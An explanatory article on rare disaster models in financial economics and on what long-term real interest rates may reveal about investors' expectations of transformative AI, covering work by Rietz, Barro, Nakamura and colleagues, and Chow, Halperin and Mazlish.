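# Rare disaster models and reading catastrophe risk from asset prices

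## How can a small chance of economic collapse explain the returns on shares and bonds?

Rare disaster models in financial economics explain the returns on shares and bonds by a small chance, in any given year, that a country's output and consumption will collapse. Thomas Rietz, an economist at the University of Iowa, proposed the idea in 1988, and Robert Barro of Harvard revived it in 2006 with a count of the twentieth century's economic collapses. In their 2015 survey, *Disaster Risk and its Implications for Asset Pricing*, Tsai and Wachter ranked it among the leading explanations for the behavior of the stock market and interest rates. Economists have since used the same pricing theory to study whether interest rates reveal what investors expect from transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

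The models start from the gap between the returns on shares and on government bonds. A share is a claim on part of a company's profits, so its payments rise and fall with those profits. A government bond is a loan that a government promises to repay in fixed payments, and a bill is a bond that runs for a year or less. A bond's yield is the yearly return from buying it at today's price and holding it to the end, so the yield falls when the price rises. The real interest rate is an interest rate minus expected inflation, and it measures a saver's gain in goods rather than money.

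Over long periods, shares have returned far more than safe bonds. US shares have returned 6.6 percent a year after inflation since 1900, compared with 1.6 percent for bonds and 0.5 percent for Treasury bills, according to figures from UBS's *Global Investment Returns Yearbook* (2026) reported by Investment Officer, a financial news outlet. At those rates, a dollar in shares would have multiplied its purchasing power about 3,100 times over 126 years, while a dollar in bills would not quite have doubled it. Economists call the difference between the average return on shares and the return on safe bonds the equity premium.

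The obvious explanation for the returns on shares is that shares are risky and people want compensation for holding them. It is harder to judge how much compensation the risk justifies, because that requires a theory of what a risk is worth.

### The pricing equation

Suppose a person can buy an asset today at price P, and the asset will pay an uncertain amount X next year. One more unit of the asset costs P units of consumption now. How much that sacrifice hurts depends on the person's marginal utility, the value to them of one more unit of consumption, which is higher when they are poorer. In return they get X units of consumption next year, each worth whatever marginal utility turns out to be then, with a small discount for impatience. If the expected gain is larger than the sacrifice, the person should buy more. If it is smaller, they should sell. They stop trading when the two are equal:

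P · u′(C₀) = E[β · u′(C₁) · X]

C₀ and C₁ stand for consumption now and next year, u′ for marginal utility, and β for impatience (a number slightly below one). E is the average over everything that might happen, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Economists call this condition the Euler equation. Dividing both sides by today's marginal utility gives the form that Cochrane, in *Consumption-Based Model and Overview*, treats as the central formula of asset pricing:

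P = E[m · X], where m = β · u′(C₁) / u′(C₀)

The stochastic discount factor, m, is the value today of one unit of consumption in a future state of the world, divided by the probability of that state. The same m applies to every asset, so if two assets have the same average payoff next year, their prices can differ only because one tends to pay more in states where an extra unit of consumption is worth more. Cochrane's example is house insurance. People buy it knowing that they will lose money on average, because it pays when their house has burned down and they need the money most. Shares tend to pay well when people are already rich and badly when they are poor, so their price has to be low relative to their average payoff, which means their average return is high.

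To get numbers from the equation, most models assume that marginal utility equals C^(−γ), where C is consumption. The exponent γ is risk aversion, the speed at which marginal utility rises as consumption falls. At γ = 4, halving a person's consumption multiplies their marginal utility by 2⁴, or 16. In this simple setup, 1/γ is also the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily people shift consumption between dates when the interest rate changes.

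The safe interest rate follows from the same equation. A perfectly safe bond pays one unit whatever happens, so its price is just the average of m. If consumption growth varies in the familiar bell-shaped way around an average g, with standard deviation σ, the safe real rate works out to

r = δ + γg − ½γ²σ²

where δ is the yearly rate of impatience. Growth raises the rate, because people who expect to be richer next year have little reason to save and need a high return to persuade them. Uncertainty lowers it, because people save against bad years.

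### The equity premium puzzle

Mehra and Prescott (1985), in *The Equity Premium*, asked whether a model of this kind could reproduce historical US returns. Between 1889 and 1978, shares returned an average of 6.98 percent a year after inflation and short-term safe debt returned 0.80 percent, a premium of 6.18 percentage points. They built a model economy whose consumption grew and fluctuated as US consumption had, and tried every level of impatience and every γ up to 10. With the safe rate held between 0 and 4 percent, the largest premium it produced was 0.35 percentage points.

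If shares are a claim on the economy's whole output and output has only ordinary fluctuations, the premium is approximately γσ². Consumption growth in rich countries since the 1950s has had a standard deviation of around 2 percent a year. With γ = 4, that justifies a premium of 4 × 0.02² = 0.0016, or 0.16 percentage points, so ordinary recessions are too mild to explain a premium of 7 points. Reaching 7 points at the same volatility would require a γ of 175, and a 1 percent fall in consumption would then make an extra unit of consumption almost six times as valuable. People don't behave that way, and the usual estimates of γ in finance run from about 2 to 5.

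The safe rate is just as hard to explain. With impatience of 3 percent a year, growth of 2.5 percent and γ = 4, the formula gives a safe real rate of 12.7 percent, but actual rates have been below 2 percent. Mehra and Prescott suspected that this might be the deeper part of the puzzle. A higher γ helps explain the premium, but in a growing economy it also makes people less willing to save for a richer future, which pushes the predicted safe rate even further above actual rates.

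### Rietz's crash

In Mehra and Prescott's model, consumption growth was either a little above or a little below its average, about equally often. Rietz (1988), in *The Equity Risk Premium*, kept their model and added a third possibility, a rare crash that never happens twice in a row. After a crash, growth returns to normal, but from a lower level. Rietz calculated that it would take 38 years of average growth to recover from a crash that halves output.

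Rietz tried three sizes of crash and looked for combinations of probability and risk aversion that came close to the historical returns. Some of the combinations that worked were these:

| Effect of a crash | Chance per year | Risk aversion γ | Safe rate | Equity premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output falls to half its normal level | 0.3% | 5.3 | 0.89% | 6.15 points |
| Output falls to half its normal level | 0.08% | 7.0 | 0.82% | 6.18 points |
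| Consumption falls by a quarter | 1.4% | 8.85 | 0.84% | 6.49 points |
| Nearly all output disappears | 0.01% | 1.59 | 0.86% | 6.17 points |

The worse the possible crash, the less likely it has to be, and the less risk-averse investors have to be, to explain the returns on shares and bonds. Rietz also pointed out that returns on shares would look too high over a period without a crash, because shareholders would have been compensated for the risk of a crash that didn't happen.

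Rietz compared the halving of output to the fall in US industrial production between 1929 and 1932, and the loss of a quarter of consumption to the fall in US consumer spending between 1929 and 1933, though his model puts each fall into a single year. But the Euler equation uses consumption, and the crash that resembles the US consumption record requires a γ of nearly 9. On US evidence alone, Rietz's solution therefore required either rather risk-averse investors or a catastrophe that the country had never had.

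### Barro's count of disasters

Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, thought that economists had passed over Rietz's argument for this reason, and looked for such disasters in other countries. The sample was 35 countries with long records of output, made up of twenty members of the OECD (the club of mostly rich economies), eight Latin American countries and seven Asian ones. Barro counted every fall of 15 percent or more in real output per person between 1900 and 2000, measuring each from start to finish, so a six-year war counted as one event. Barro excluded five slumps after the world wars because they mostly reflected governments cutting military spending while consumers went on spending as before.

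The remaining 60 events, spread over 35 countries and 100 years, give a probability of 1.7 percent per country per year. The falls ranged from 15 to 64 percent and averaged 29 percent; 24 of them were 30 percent or more, and ten were 45 percent or more. The United States appears once, with a 31 percent fall in the Great Depression. Germany and Greece each lost 64 percent in or just after the Second World War. The 15 percent cutoff is arbitrary, as Barro conceded, but adding 21 smaller contractions of 10 to 14 percent barely changed the results.

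A simplified case shows what a disaster of this kind does to prices. Let p be the yearly probability of a disaster and b the share of consumption lost, and assume for now that companies have no debt and that government bonds never default. A shareholder's average yearly loss from disasters is p·b. But the loss arrives when each unit of consumption is worth (1−b)^(−γ) times as much as usual, so in terms of what it costs the shareholder it counts as p·b·(1−b)^(−γ). The difference between the two is the extra return that shares must offer:

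added premium = p · b · ((1−b)^(−γ) − 1)

With γ = 4, p = 1.7 percent and a loss of 30 percent, marginal utility rises about 4.2 times and the added premium is about 1.6 percentage points, ten times the premium that ordinary fluctuations would produce. With a loss of 50 percent, marginal utility rises 16 times and the added premium is about 12.8 points. With a loss of 15 percent, the added premium is only 0.2 points.

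The safe bond moves the other way. It still pays in full after the collapse, when its payment is worth most, so people bid up its price and accept a lower return:

fall in the safe rate = p · ((1−b)^(−γ) − 1)

For the 30 percent loss this comes to about 5.4 points, which would bring the safe rate down from 12.7 percent in the disaster-free model to 7.3. The expected return on shares falls too, by about 3.8 points in this example, partly because people who fear a collapse want more savings of every kind. Because the safe rate falls further, the same small probability also widens the premium. These results assume that bondholders survive the disaster to be paid. *Rare Events and the Equity Premium* (Barro 2005), an earlier version of the work, distinguishes such disasters from the end of the world, the prospect of which raises safe rates.

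Because the effect rises so steeply with b, the average size of a disaster is a poor guide to how much disasters add to the premium. Applying the premium formula to each of Barro's sixty contractions shows that the ten falls of 45 percent or more supply about 85 percent of the total. All ten belong to the Second World War, and Germany and Greece supply more than a third of the total. Barro made a similar point with disasters of a fixed size. A premium of 7 points would require a yearly disaster probability of only 1 percent if every disaster cut output by 50 percent, but nearly 14 percent if every disaster cut it by 25 percent.

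### Default, debt and the fit to the data

Government bonds are not safe in every disaster. In the Great Depression, shares in the countries with records lost an average of 15.3 percent a year after inflation while bills gained 7.5 percent, as the theory requires. In the Second World War, shares lost 13.5 percent a year and bills lost 18.0, mostly because inflation reduced the value of fixed payments. Barro treated such inflation as partial default. About 25 of the 60 disasters seemed to involve it, so the model gives bills a 40 percent chance of partial default in a disaster, with losses equal to the fraction the economy loses. This weakens the insurance that bills provide and cuts the disaster premium by 40 percent. With Barro's mix of disaster sizes and γ = 4, the possibility of default lowers the premium on shares in companies without debt from about 5.9 points to 3.6.

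Corporate debt, by contrast, raises the premium on shares, because lenders have first claim on a company's income and shareholders therefore carry more of the risk. US companies owed about 50 cents for each dollar of shareholders' money, which multiplies the premium by 1.5. The table compares the model's yearly real returns with the averages for the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

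| | Shares | Bills | Equity premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, no disasters, no company debt | 12.8% | 12.7% | 0.16 points |
| Model, p = 1.7%, γ = 4, no company debt | 7.1% | 3.5% | 3.6 points |
| Model, p = 1.7%, γ = 4, with company debt | 8.9% | 3.5% | 5.4 points |
| Model, p = 1.7%, γ = 3, with company debt | 8.4% | 6.1% | 2.4 points |
| Model, p = 2.5%, γ = 4, with company debt | 7.1% | −0.7% | 7.8 points |
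| G7 average, 1954–2004 | 8.7% | 1.7% | 7.0 points |
| G7 average, longest records | 7.1% | −0.1% | 7.2 points |

With γ = 4 and company debt, the model explains most of the premium, though its safe rate is still nearly two points above the postwar average. Matching a 7-point premium exactly requires γ = 4.3 or a disaster probability of 2.2 percent. These adjustments are small, but the premium is also sensitive to reductions in γ. Lowering it from 4 to 3, which is still well inside the usual range, removes more than half of the premium.

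The absence of the crashes Rietz remarked on adds little to the measured premium. Barro calculated that looking only at disaster-free years raises it by about 0.4 percentage points. Nearly all of the premium in the model comes from the weight people put on the worst outcomes, and it would be there even in a sample with its full share of disasters.

Barro's model also treats each disaster as a single instant, when the real ones took years. Allowing for the growth that countries missed during those years makes the disasters larger and raises the premium on debt-free shares from 3.6 to 6.4 points. Spreading the losses over periods of three to five years brings it back to between 3.8 and 4.6, so the two corrections largely offset each other. (Later economists pressed harder on the timing of the losses, and on the size of the disasters themselves.)

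If fear of disaster lowers safe interest rates, they should fall when disaster looks more likely. Barro found some evidence of this in American wars. The expected real return on short-term safe debt was −6.6 percent in 1864, −5.7 percent in 1918 and −6.8 percent in 1942, whereas most models predict that heavy war spending will raise real rates. But the evidence is rough, because for years before 1947 Barro had to estimate expected inflation from the previous year's inflation. The same method gives high real rates, of 5 to 7 percent, for 1931 to 1933, when fear of collapse should have been greatest. Barro argued that people had not foreseen the falling prices of those years, so the returns they expected were lower than these estimates.

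If the probability of disaster is constant, the model cannot explain why share returns vary as much as they do. In decades without a disaster, the model's share returns vary by about 2 percent a year, in step with output, while actual returns varied by 23 percent. Barro suggested that the probability changes over time, and estimated that yearly movements of around a third of a percentage point could produce the observed swings in share prices relative to earnings.

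## Can a disaster probability be recovered from market prices?

Barro's calculation began with a disaster probability taken from history and ended with an equity premium. Finding out what investors believe means running the calculation backwards, from the premium to the probability, and in that direction it has no single answer. The simplified premium formula turns three unknowns (the yearly probability p, the loss b and risk aversion γ) into one number, and many combinations give the same number. Each of these adds about 2.7 percentage points to the premium:

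| Yearly probability | Loss of consumption | Risk aversion γ | Fall in the safe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 40% | 4 | 6.7 points |
| 2.8% | 30% | 4 | 8.9 points |
| 1.85% | 40% | 3 | 6.7 points |
| 3.8% | 40% | 2 | 6.8 points |

The safe rate helps a little. In the simplified formulas, the added premium divided by the fall in the safe rate equals b, so someone who knew both could work out the size of the loss. But only the safe rate itself is observable, and calculating the fall requires knowing the rate that would prevail without disasters, which depends on impatience and expected growth. If people were about two points a year more impatient, the second row would produce the same safe rate as the first. Even knowing b would not distinguish the three rows with a 40 percent loss, which have almost the same premium and fall in the safe rate although their probabilities differ by a factor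 of nearly four.

Market prices reflect the probability of a state multiplied by marginal utility in that state. Leaving aside impatience and growth, a contract that pays one dollar if the 40 percent collapse happens and nothing otherwise is worth about 7.7 cents when the chance of collapse is 1 percent and γ = 4. It would be worth about the same with a 1.7 percent chance and γ = 3, or a 2.8 percent chance and γ = 2. Dividing the contract's price by the price of a safe bond gives the risk-neutral probability, here about 7 percent. This is the probability that a person indifferent to risk would infer from the price. Recovering the true probability from it requires knowing how much worse off people expect to be in the collapse.

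### Did interest rates move with the danger?

Another approach is to find a time when the danger changed for known reasons and see what prices did. Mehra and Prescott suggested this in their 1988 reply to Rietz. They doubted that his disasters were plausible, because even with γ at 10 his model needed a 1-in-100 yearly chance of a 25 percent fall in consumption, and they saw no such event in the American record. They also thought that interest rates had moved the wrong way. People probably feared another depression just after the Second World War, so real rates should have risen as the fear faded. The danger of nuclear war was low before 1945, and higher before the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 than after it. They wrote that real rates had not followed these changes.

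Barro doubted that the end of the war had made a depression seem more likely. On nuclear war, he answered that the danger raises both the probability of a disaster and the probability that bondholders go unpaid, which push the safe rate in opposite directions. In the 2006 model, raising the yearly disaster probability from 1.7 to 1.8 percent lowers the expected return on bills by about half a percentage point, but raising the chance of partial default in a disaster from 40 to 49 percent cancels the effect. The model therefore makes no clear prediction about the missile crisis. This answers the objection, but it adds a fourth unknown to the three above. A low bond yield could now mean either more fear of collapse or more trust in the government to pay.

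Inflation-linked bonds remove part of the difficulty. The US Treasury has issued these bonds, called TIPS, since 1997. Because their payments rise with inflation, their yield directly measures a real interest rate. Barro reported that the ten-year yield averaged 3.8 percent from 1997 until August 2001, and 2.2 percent from October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, until August 2005. The fall fits the theory, but the yield had already dropped from 4.2 to 3.3 percent between May 2000 and August 2001, perhaps because the internet boom was ending, so fear of disaster can't account for the whole decline.

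Share prices give clearer evidence from the missile crisis. Finer, in a University of Chicago dissertation, found that companies headquartered in places that experts and the public thought more exposed to nuclear attack had lower returns during the crisis, so investors evidently did react to the danger. But comparing cities shows only which companies investors thought more exposed. Estimating an overall probability would require an independent measure of the risk. Barro considered using the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets to show how close it thinks the world is to catastrophe, but rejected it as ideological.

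### Taking the probability from history

If prices can't separate the unknowns, the historical record might supply p and b, leaving only γ to find. Barro and Ursúa (2008) rebuilt the record for this purpose in *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870*. Barro's earlier count had used output instead of consumption, and the two can move in opposite directions in a war. British output rose during both world wars while consumer spending fell sharply. The older output data also had gaps that the economic historian Angus Maddison had filled with guesses. For example, he had assumed that Mexico's output followed a smooth trend through its revolution and civil war.

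Barro and Ursúa counted every fall of 10 percent or more in consumption data for 24 countries and output data for 36. They found 95 crises in consumption and 152 in output, which gives a probability of about 3.5 percent a year, an average loss of 21 to 22 percent and an average length of three and a half years. With these figures, a γ of 3.5 was enough to produce a premium of about 7 points on shares in companies with debt. This is a good answer to the objection that such disasters are implausible, at least for countries other than the United States. But the result did not hold when they excluded wars, so the explanation still depends on the kind of disaster in which government bonds have done worst.

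The new probability is twice Barro's earlier 1.7 percent, partly because the size cutoff is lower, so a disaster probability means little without the sizes of the disasters it covers. Missing data are also a problem, because record-keeping tends to stop in the worst crises. Barro and Ursúa left out Malaysia and Singapore, which have no figures for most of the Second World War, because counting only the years with data would have made disasters look too rare.

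It is harder to know whether investors judge the odds from the same sample as historians. Using these frequencies as investors' beliefs assumes that the odds are roughly the same across countries and over time. In the OECD countries that Barro and Ursúa studied, the standard deviation of yearly consumption growth was 8.7 percent between 1914 and 1947 and 2.6 percent from 1948 to 2006. An investor who thinks conditions like those of 1914 to 1947 could return will value a bond very differently from one who thinks they are over, and the historical record doesn't show which investor sets the price.

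### Disasters that take years and partly reverse

The early models also assumed that each collapse happened all at once and that the loss was permanent. Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues dropped both assumptions in *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* (2013). They used a century of consumption data for 24 countries to estimate when each country entered a disaster, how long it lasted and how much of the loss was permanent. The team reported in a 2010 column for CEPR, a network of economists, that a country had a 1.7 percent chance of entering a disaster each year. The average disaster lasted six and a half years and cut consumption by 30 percent, but the long-run loss was only 14 percent.

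These changes make disasters much less frightening to shareholders. If half of the loss will be reversed, shares keep more of their value. When a disaster unfolds over years, share prices fall early but much of the fall in consumption comes later, so the worst returns no longer coincide with the lowest consumption. Matching the observed premium required a γ of about 6.5. A γ of 4.5 would have been enough if the disasters had been permanent, and about 3 if they had also been instantaneous.

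The disaster probability inferred from prices depends heavily on the choice of risk aversion, γ. In the simplified formula with a 30 percent loss, a premium that implies a 1 percent yearly probability at γ = 6.5 implies nearly 5 percent at γ = 3.

The slower disasters also required a different description of preferences. With the elasticity of intertemporal substitution fixed at 1/γ, a risk-averse person is also very reluctant to let consumption fall from one year to the next. At the start of a long disaster, such a person rushes to save, which makes share prices jump in the model just as the economy starts to collapse. To avoid this, Nakamura and colleagues used Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences, which allow γ and the elasticity to vary separately, and set the elasticity at 2.

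Ghosh and Julliard (2012), in *Can Rare Events Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?*, kept the simplest preferences and asked whether the disasters on record are frequent enough to explain the premium. An ordinary estimate of risk aversion, γ, gives every year in the sample equal weight, so if a country has had fewer disasters than expected, its investors look more risk-averse than they are. Ghosh and Julliard instead let the weights differ across years and chose the ones that satisfied the Euler equation while departing as little as possible from the data. If the puzzle came from too few disasters in the sample, this should have produced a moderate γ. On US data for 1929 to 2009, the estimate was 28.5, with less than a 2 percent chance that the true value was 10 or below.

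The United States has been luckier than most countries, so Ghosh and Julliard also replaced the years of the Great Depression in the US data with disasters from abroad, drawn from 58 episodes in 25 countries in which both consumption and share prices had crashed. To explain the equity premium, such disasters would have to happen every 6 to 10 years, whereas Barro's probability of 1.7 percent a year means one every 59 years. Ghosh and Julliard attributed the gap to treating a collapse that lasted several years as if it had happened in one. They also simulated histories from the distribution that would explain the premium with low risk aversion, and the equity premium puzzle rarely appeared in them.

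This is strong evidence against the original calibration, but the required frequency depends on the assumed preferences. With Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences, bad news about later years affects prices at once, and Nakamura and colleagues found that spreading out a permanent disaster raised the required γ only from about 3 to about 4.5.

In *Rare Events and Long-Run Risks* (2016), Barro and Jin combined such disasters with long-run risk, a rival explanation of the premium in which investors fear small but persistent changes in the growth rate and its volatility. They estimated both from 4,814 annual observations in 42 economies. Matching the premium required a γ of 5.9 with both risks, 6.4 with disasters alone and about 18 with long-run risk alone. Disasters therefore explain most of the premium in their model, though Barro and Jin thought even 5.9 was unrealistically high.

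Their results also show that even a well-measured history of disasters only loosely constrains prices. With the same estimated disasters, the model gives a premium of 3.1 points at γ = 4 and 22.1 points at γ = 10. With γ held at 5.9, lowering the elasticity from 2 to 1.1 reduces the premium from about 7 points to 2.9. There is also no single disaster probability to recover. They estimated that a country that is at peace and growing normally has a 0.66 percent chance of entering a disaster in a typical year, but a 36 percent chance if the rest of the world is in a disaster.

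### Letting the risk change over time

Barro and Jin kept these probabilities fixed, and share returns in their model had a standard deviation of 9.6 percent a year, compared with 24.5 percent in the data. Two earlier papers had addressed this gap by letting disaster risk vary. Gabaix's *Variable Rare Disasters* (2012) varies how badly each asset would do in a disaster. When investors come to expect a company's profits to hold up less well, its share price falls even if the economy is growing as usual. Wachter's 2013 paper on stock market volatility lets the yearly probability of a disaster move up and down around an average. When the probability rises, safe bonds become more expensive. Shares fall because dividends would shrink by more than consumption in a disaster.

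In Barro's 2006 model, a permanent rise in the disaster probability from 1.7 to 2.5 percent raises the ratio of share prices to earnings from 19.6 to 37, because the extra saving outweighs people's dislike of risky shares. Barro and Jin set the elasticity of intertemporal substitution above 1, which makes greater uncertainty lower share prices relative to dividends. So an observer who sees share prices fall can't tell whether investors think disaster has become more or less likely without assuming a value for this elasticity.

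Letting the disaster probability vary explains volatile share prices but adds an unknown for every date. If a researcher infers the probability from share prices, the model will fit those prices automatically, and only some other price can test it. Barro tested it with interest rates. Movements in the probability large enough to explain the swings in share prices would move the expected return on bills by about 1.8 percentage points a year, which matched the unpredictable variation in actual US returns from 1880 to 2004. But actual returns include surprises in inflation, so the returns people expected probably varied less, which weakens the match.

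### What options add

Option prices show more directly how investors price a crash. A put option on a share index gives its owner the right to sell the index at a fixed price, the strike, on a future date. If the index stands at 100, a put with a strike of 60 pays only if the index loses more than 40 percent. Someone who buys that put and sells another with a strike of 59 will receive one dollar if the index ends below 59, and nothing if it ends above 60. This is close to the contract described earlier. The prices of similar pairs at other strikes give the risk-neutral probability of falls of every size, so an analyst can use them to distinguish a likely small crash from an unlikely large one, which isn't possible with the equity premium.

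Puts that pay only in a crash cost more than ordinary fluctuations would justify, which Tsai and Wachter count among the facts that disaster models can explain. But the probabilities inferred from option prices are still risk-neutral, and they describe share prices instead of consumption. Backus, Chernov and Martin (2011), in *Disasters implied by equity index options*, tried to address both problems. They compared the stochastic discount factors of disaster models with those of option-pricing models, compared the option prices that a disaster model predicts with actual prices, and worked out the distribution of consumption growth that options imply. Option prices confirmed that extreme events matter for asset returns, but the disasters they implied were more modest than those in the historical data.

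One reading of option prices is that investors never expected anything as bad as the 1940s. But in *Option Prices in a Model with Stochastic Disaster Risk*, Seo and Wachter showed that disasters of historical size also fit these prices if their probability varies over time. Since both readings fit the same prices, we need a model to infer investors' beliefs about disasters, even from options.

Options are least informative about events that would prevent them from paying. A put on a share index is worth something in a crash only if its owner is alive, the exchange is working and the clearing house that guarantees the payment is solvent. Let s be the probability that the world's people and institutions survive until the option expires, and suppose that otherwise neither options nor bonds pay anything. Using the pricing equation from the previous section,

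price of the put = s · E[m · X, given survival]

price of the safe bond = s · E[m, given survival]

Dividing option-implied prices by the bond price gives the risk-neutral probabilities. Both prices are proportional to s, the chance that no final catastrophe occurs, so s cancels. If nothing else changes, the probabilities are the same whether the chance of a final catastrophe is zero or 5 percent. If the bond would still pay after such a catastrophe but the option would not, the put becomes cheaper, and a crash looks less likely than it is. If neither would pay, a lower s still reduces the bond's price, so a search for signs of a final catastrophe has to start with the level of interest rates.

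## What would investors' belief in transformative AI do to interest rates?

In a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed using the level of long-term real interest rates to judge whether investors expect transformative AI. They expanded the post into a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, in November 2023 and revised the paper in June 2026. They count AI as transformative if it either raises world economic growth above 30 percent a year or causes human extinction.

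Both prospects give people less reason to save. Someone who expects to be far richer in twenty years gains little by putting money aside for then, and someone who expects to be dead gains nothing. If people save less, borrowers have to offer more interest, so safe real rates should rise in either case. In the simplest version of the theory, with no uncertainty about growth, the safe real rate is

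r = ρ + δ + g/σ

Here ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption and σ is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. (In the earlier formula for the safe rate, δ stood for impatience and σ for the standard deviation of growth.) With ρ = 1 percent, σ = 1 and no risk of extinction, growth of 1 percent a year gives a real rate of 2 percent, which is not far from rates in rich countries. Growth of 30 percent a year gives a real rate of 31 percent. In the data that Chow and colleagues collected for the post, real rates had never exceeded 5 percent.

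Extinction risk raises the safe rate, whereas the disasters that Rietz and Barro studied lower it. A 1 percent yearly chance of extinction raises the rate by one percentage point, because each year there is a 1 percent chance that nobody will be left to collect the bond's payment. A 1 percent yearly chance of losing 40 percent of consumption, as calculated earlier, lowers it by about 6.7 points at γ = 4, so a 0.15 percent chance of such a collapse would cancel a 1 percent chance of extinction. At γ = 1, it would take a 1.5 percent chance. A low interest rate could therefore mean that investors see no danger in AI, or that they fear both extinction and a collapse they would live through.

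### A thirty-year bond

A small chance of transformative AI has much less effect on yields than the 31 percent figure suggests. Consider a bond that pays one unit of consumption in 30 years. The buyer has log utility, which means that γ and σ are both 1, and impatience of 1 percent a year. Consumption will grow by 1 percent a year for 20 years. Then, with probability q, growth jumps to 30 percent for the last ten years, and otherwise it stays at 1 percent. With continuous compounding, the price of the bond is

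P = e^(−0.3) · [(1 − q) · e^(−0.3) + q · e^(−3.2)]

The first factor discounts for 30 years of impatience. Inside the brackets, 0.3 is total growth without the jump, and 3.2 is total growth with it (20 years at 1 percent plus ten at 30 percent). The yield is −ln(P)/30.

| Chance of the jump | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 4.1% |
| 100% | 11.7% |

Such a boom would make people about 18 times richer by year 30 than otherwise, so the bond's payment would be worth about an eighteenth as much to them. If investors give the boom a 10 percent chance, nearly all of the bond's value comes from the futures with ordinary growth, and its price falls by a little under 10 percent. Spread over 30 years, that discount adds only a third of a percentage point to the yield.

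A 10 percent chance of extinction within the 30 years lowers the bond's price by exactly 10 percent, which puts its yield at 2.35 percent. The yield for the boom is 2.33 percent, so nobody could tell from the yield whether investors had extinction or a boom in mind. Assuming more risk aversion would not make the yield more sensitive to a small chance of a boom, because the bond's payment is already almost worthless to investors in a boom. If investors think there is a probability q that money will be worthless when a T-year bond pays out, its yield rises by −ln(1 − q)/T, whatever the reason.

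### Do real rates follow growth and the risk of death?

Earlier studies had found a weak or negative relationship between economic growth and real interest rates. Chow and colleagues thought this was partly because those studies estimated expected inflation poorly. They used inflation-linked bonds where these existed, and elsewhere subtracted professional inflation forecasts from ordinary yields. They compared the resulting ten-year real rates with ten-year growth forecasts, drawing on surveys that covered 89 countries.

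Among countries with inflation-linked bonds, a growth forecast one percentage point higher went with a real interest rate about 0.6 points higher, and growth forecasts accounted for 21 to 27 percent of the variation in rates. In the larger sample that relied on inflation forecasts, the coefficient was only 0.19 and growth forecasts accounted for 1 percent. The team put more trust in comparisons of changes over time, where the coefficients were all positive and averaged 0.53, but growth forecasts never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variation.

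The direction of the relationship matches the theory. Taken literally, a coefficient of 0.53 means that raising expected growth from 2 to 30 percent would add about 15 points to real rates, rather than the 28 points of a one-for-one response. Either increase would be unmistakable, but the estimate comes from forecasts of ordinary growth, and other influences on interest rates could easily hide an increase of half a point. The evidence is also only a correlation, because a planned causal test based on new patents was unfinished in 2023. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) report in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that the 2026 version again finds higher medium-term real rates when people expect faster growth and when faster growth follows.

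There is no direct evidence on the effect of extinction risk, because nobody has a reliable record of how the risk has changed. Chow and colleagues relied instead on studies of people whose life expectancy changed. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. An experiment there corrected people's overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live, and they invested more in farming and livestock. People who learned early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which reduces life expectancy to around 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

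These studies support the claim that people save less when they expect to die sooner. They don't show how much interest rates would move, because in each case other people in the economy went on saving as before. Extinction would also kill the heirs many people save for, so expecting it could reduce saving more.

Fear of nuclear war comes closer to a fear shared by everyone, but published summaries of the research on it conflict. The 2023 post reports that Americans who thought nuclear war more likely saved less, while the paper reports that they saved more. The post appears to be right, since Bruce Russett and Joel Slemrod published their survey of 431 Americans in 1993 under the title *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*. Slemrod's comparison of 19 OECD countries in the 1980s also found less saving where people feared war more. The paper reports that during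 the Cold War, US saving was higher when fear of war was higher, which may be the same mistake. In any case, a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so fear of one gives people a reason to save as well as a reason to spend.

### The level of real yields

To estimate what rates should have been in 2023, Chow and colleagues put a well-known forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra into their model. In the forecast, transformative AI had a 2 percent chance of arriving each year until 2030, rising to 4 percent from 2037, which adds up to more than 60 percent over 30 years. They assumed that its arrival had a 15 percent chance of causing extinction and would otherwise raise growth from 1.8 to 30 percent. The model gave a 30-year real rate of 5.9 percent, compared with 2.8 percent if transformative AI was impossible. The actual rate on 30-year TIPS at the end of 2022 was 1.6 percent.

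Because the model's rate was too high even without AI, they based their conclusion on the roughly three points that AI added. They inferred that investors thought transformative AI very unlikely within ten years and not especially likely within 30 to 50. Changing the probability of extinction from 0 to 100 percent moved the predicted rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent, for the reason the bond example shows. A 20 percent chance of transformative AI arriving by 2043 added only 1.1 points, and a 10 percent chance added half a point.

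The post's largest estimate is that interest rates would rise by 13 percentage points if investors gave transformative AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2027. But this assumes that the same yearly probability continues after 2027, which makes arrival within 30 years about 98 percent likely. If investors instead thought AI had a 50 percent chance of transforming the world by 2027 and would otherwise never do so, the 30-year yield would rise by only about 2.3 percentage points.

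Shorter bonds are better evidence about the near future. A 50 percent chance of extinction within ten years would add 6.9 points to a ten-year yield, but the ten-year real yield at the end of 2022 was also 1.6 percent. Investors could hardly have held that belief unless something else was lowering the yield by almost as much.

Real yields have risen since then. In a March 31, 2026 interview for the Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 or 25 years. The 1.15-point increase since 2022 is about what the model gives for a 20 percent chance of transformative AI by 2043. But Halperin attributed the rise in rates since the pandemic mainly to monetary policy and the fight against inflation. He added that AI companies' heavy borrowing to build data centers was probably raising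 rates too, which could happen even if investors did not expect 30 percent growth.

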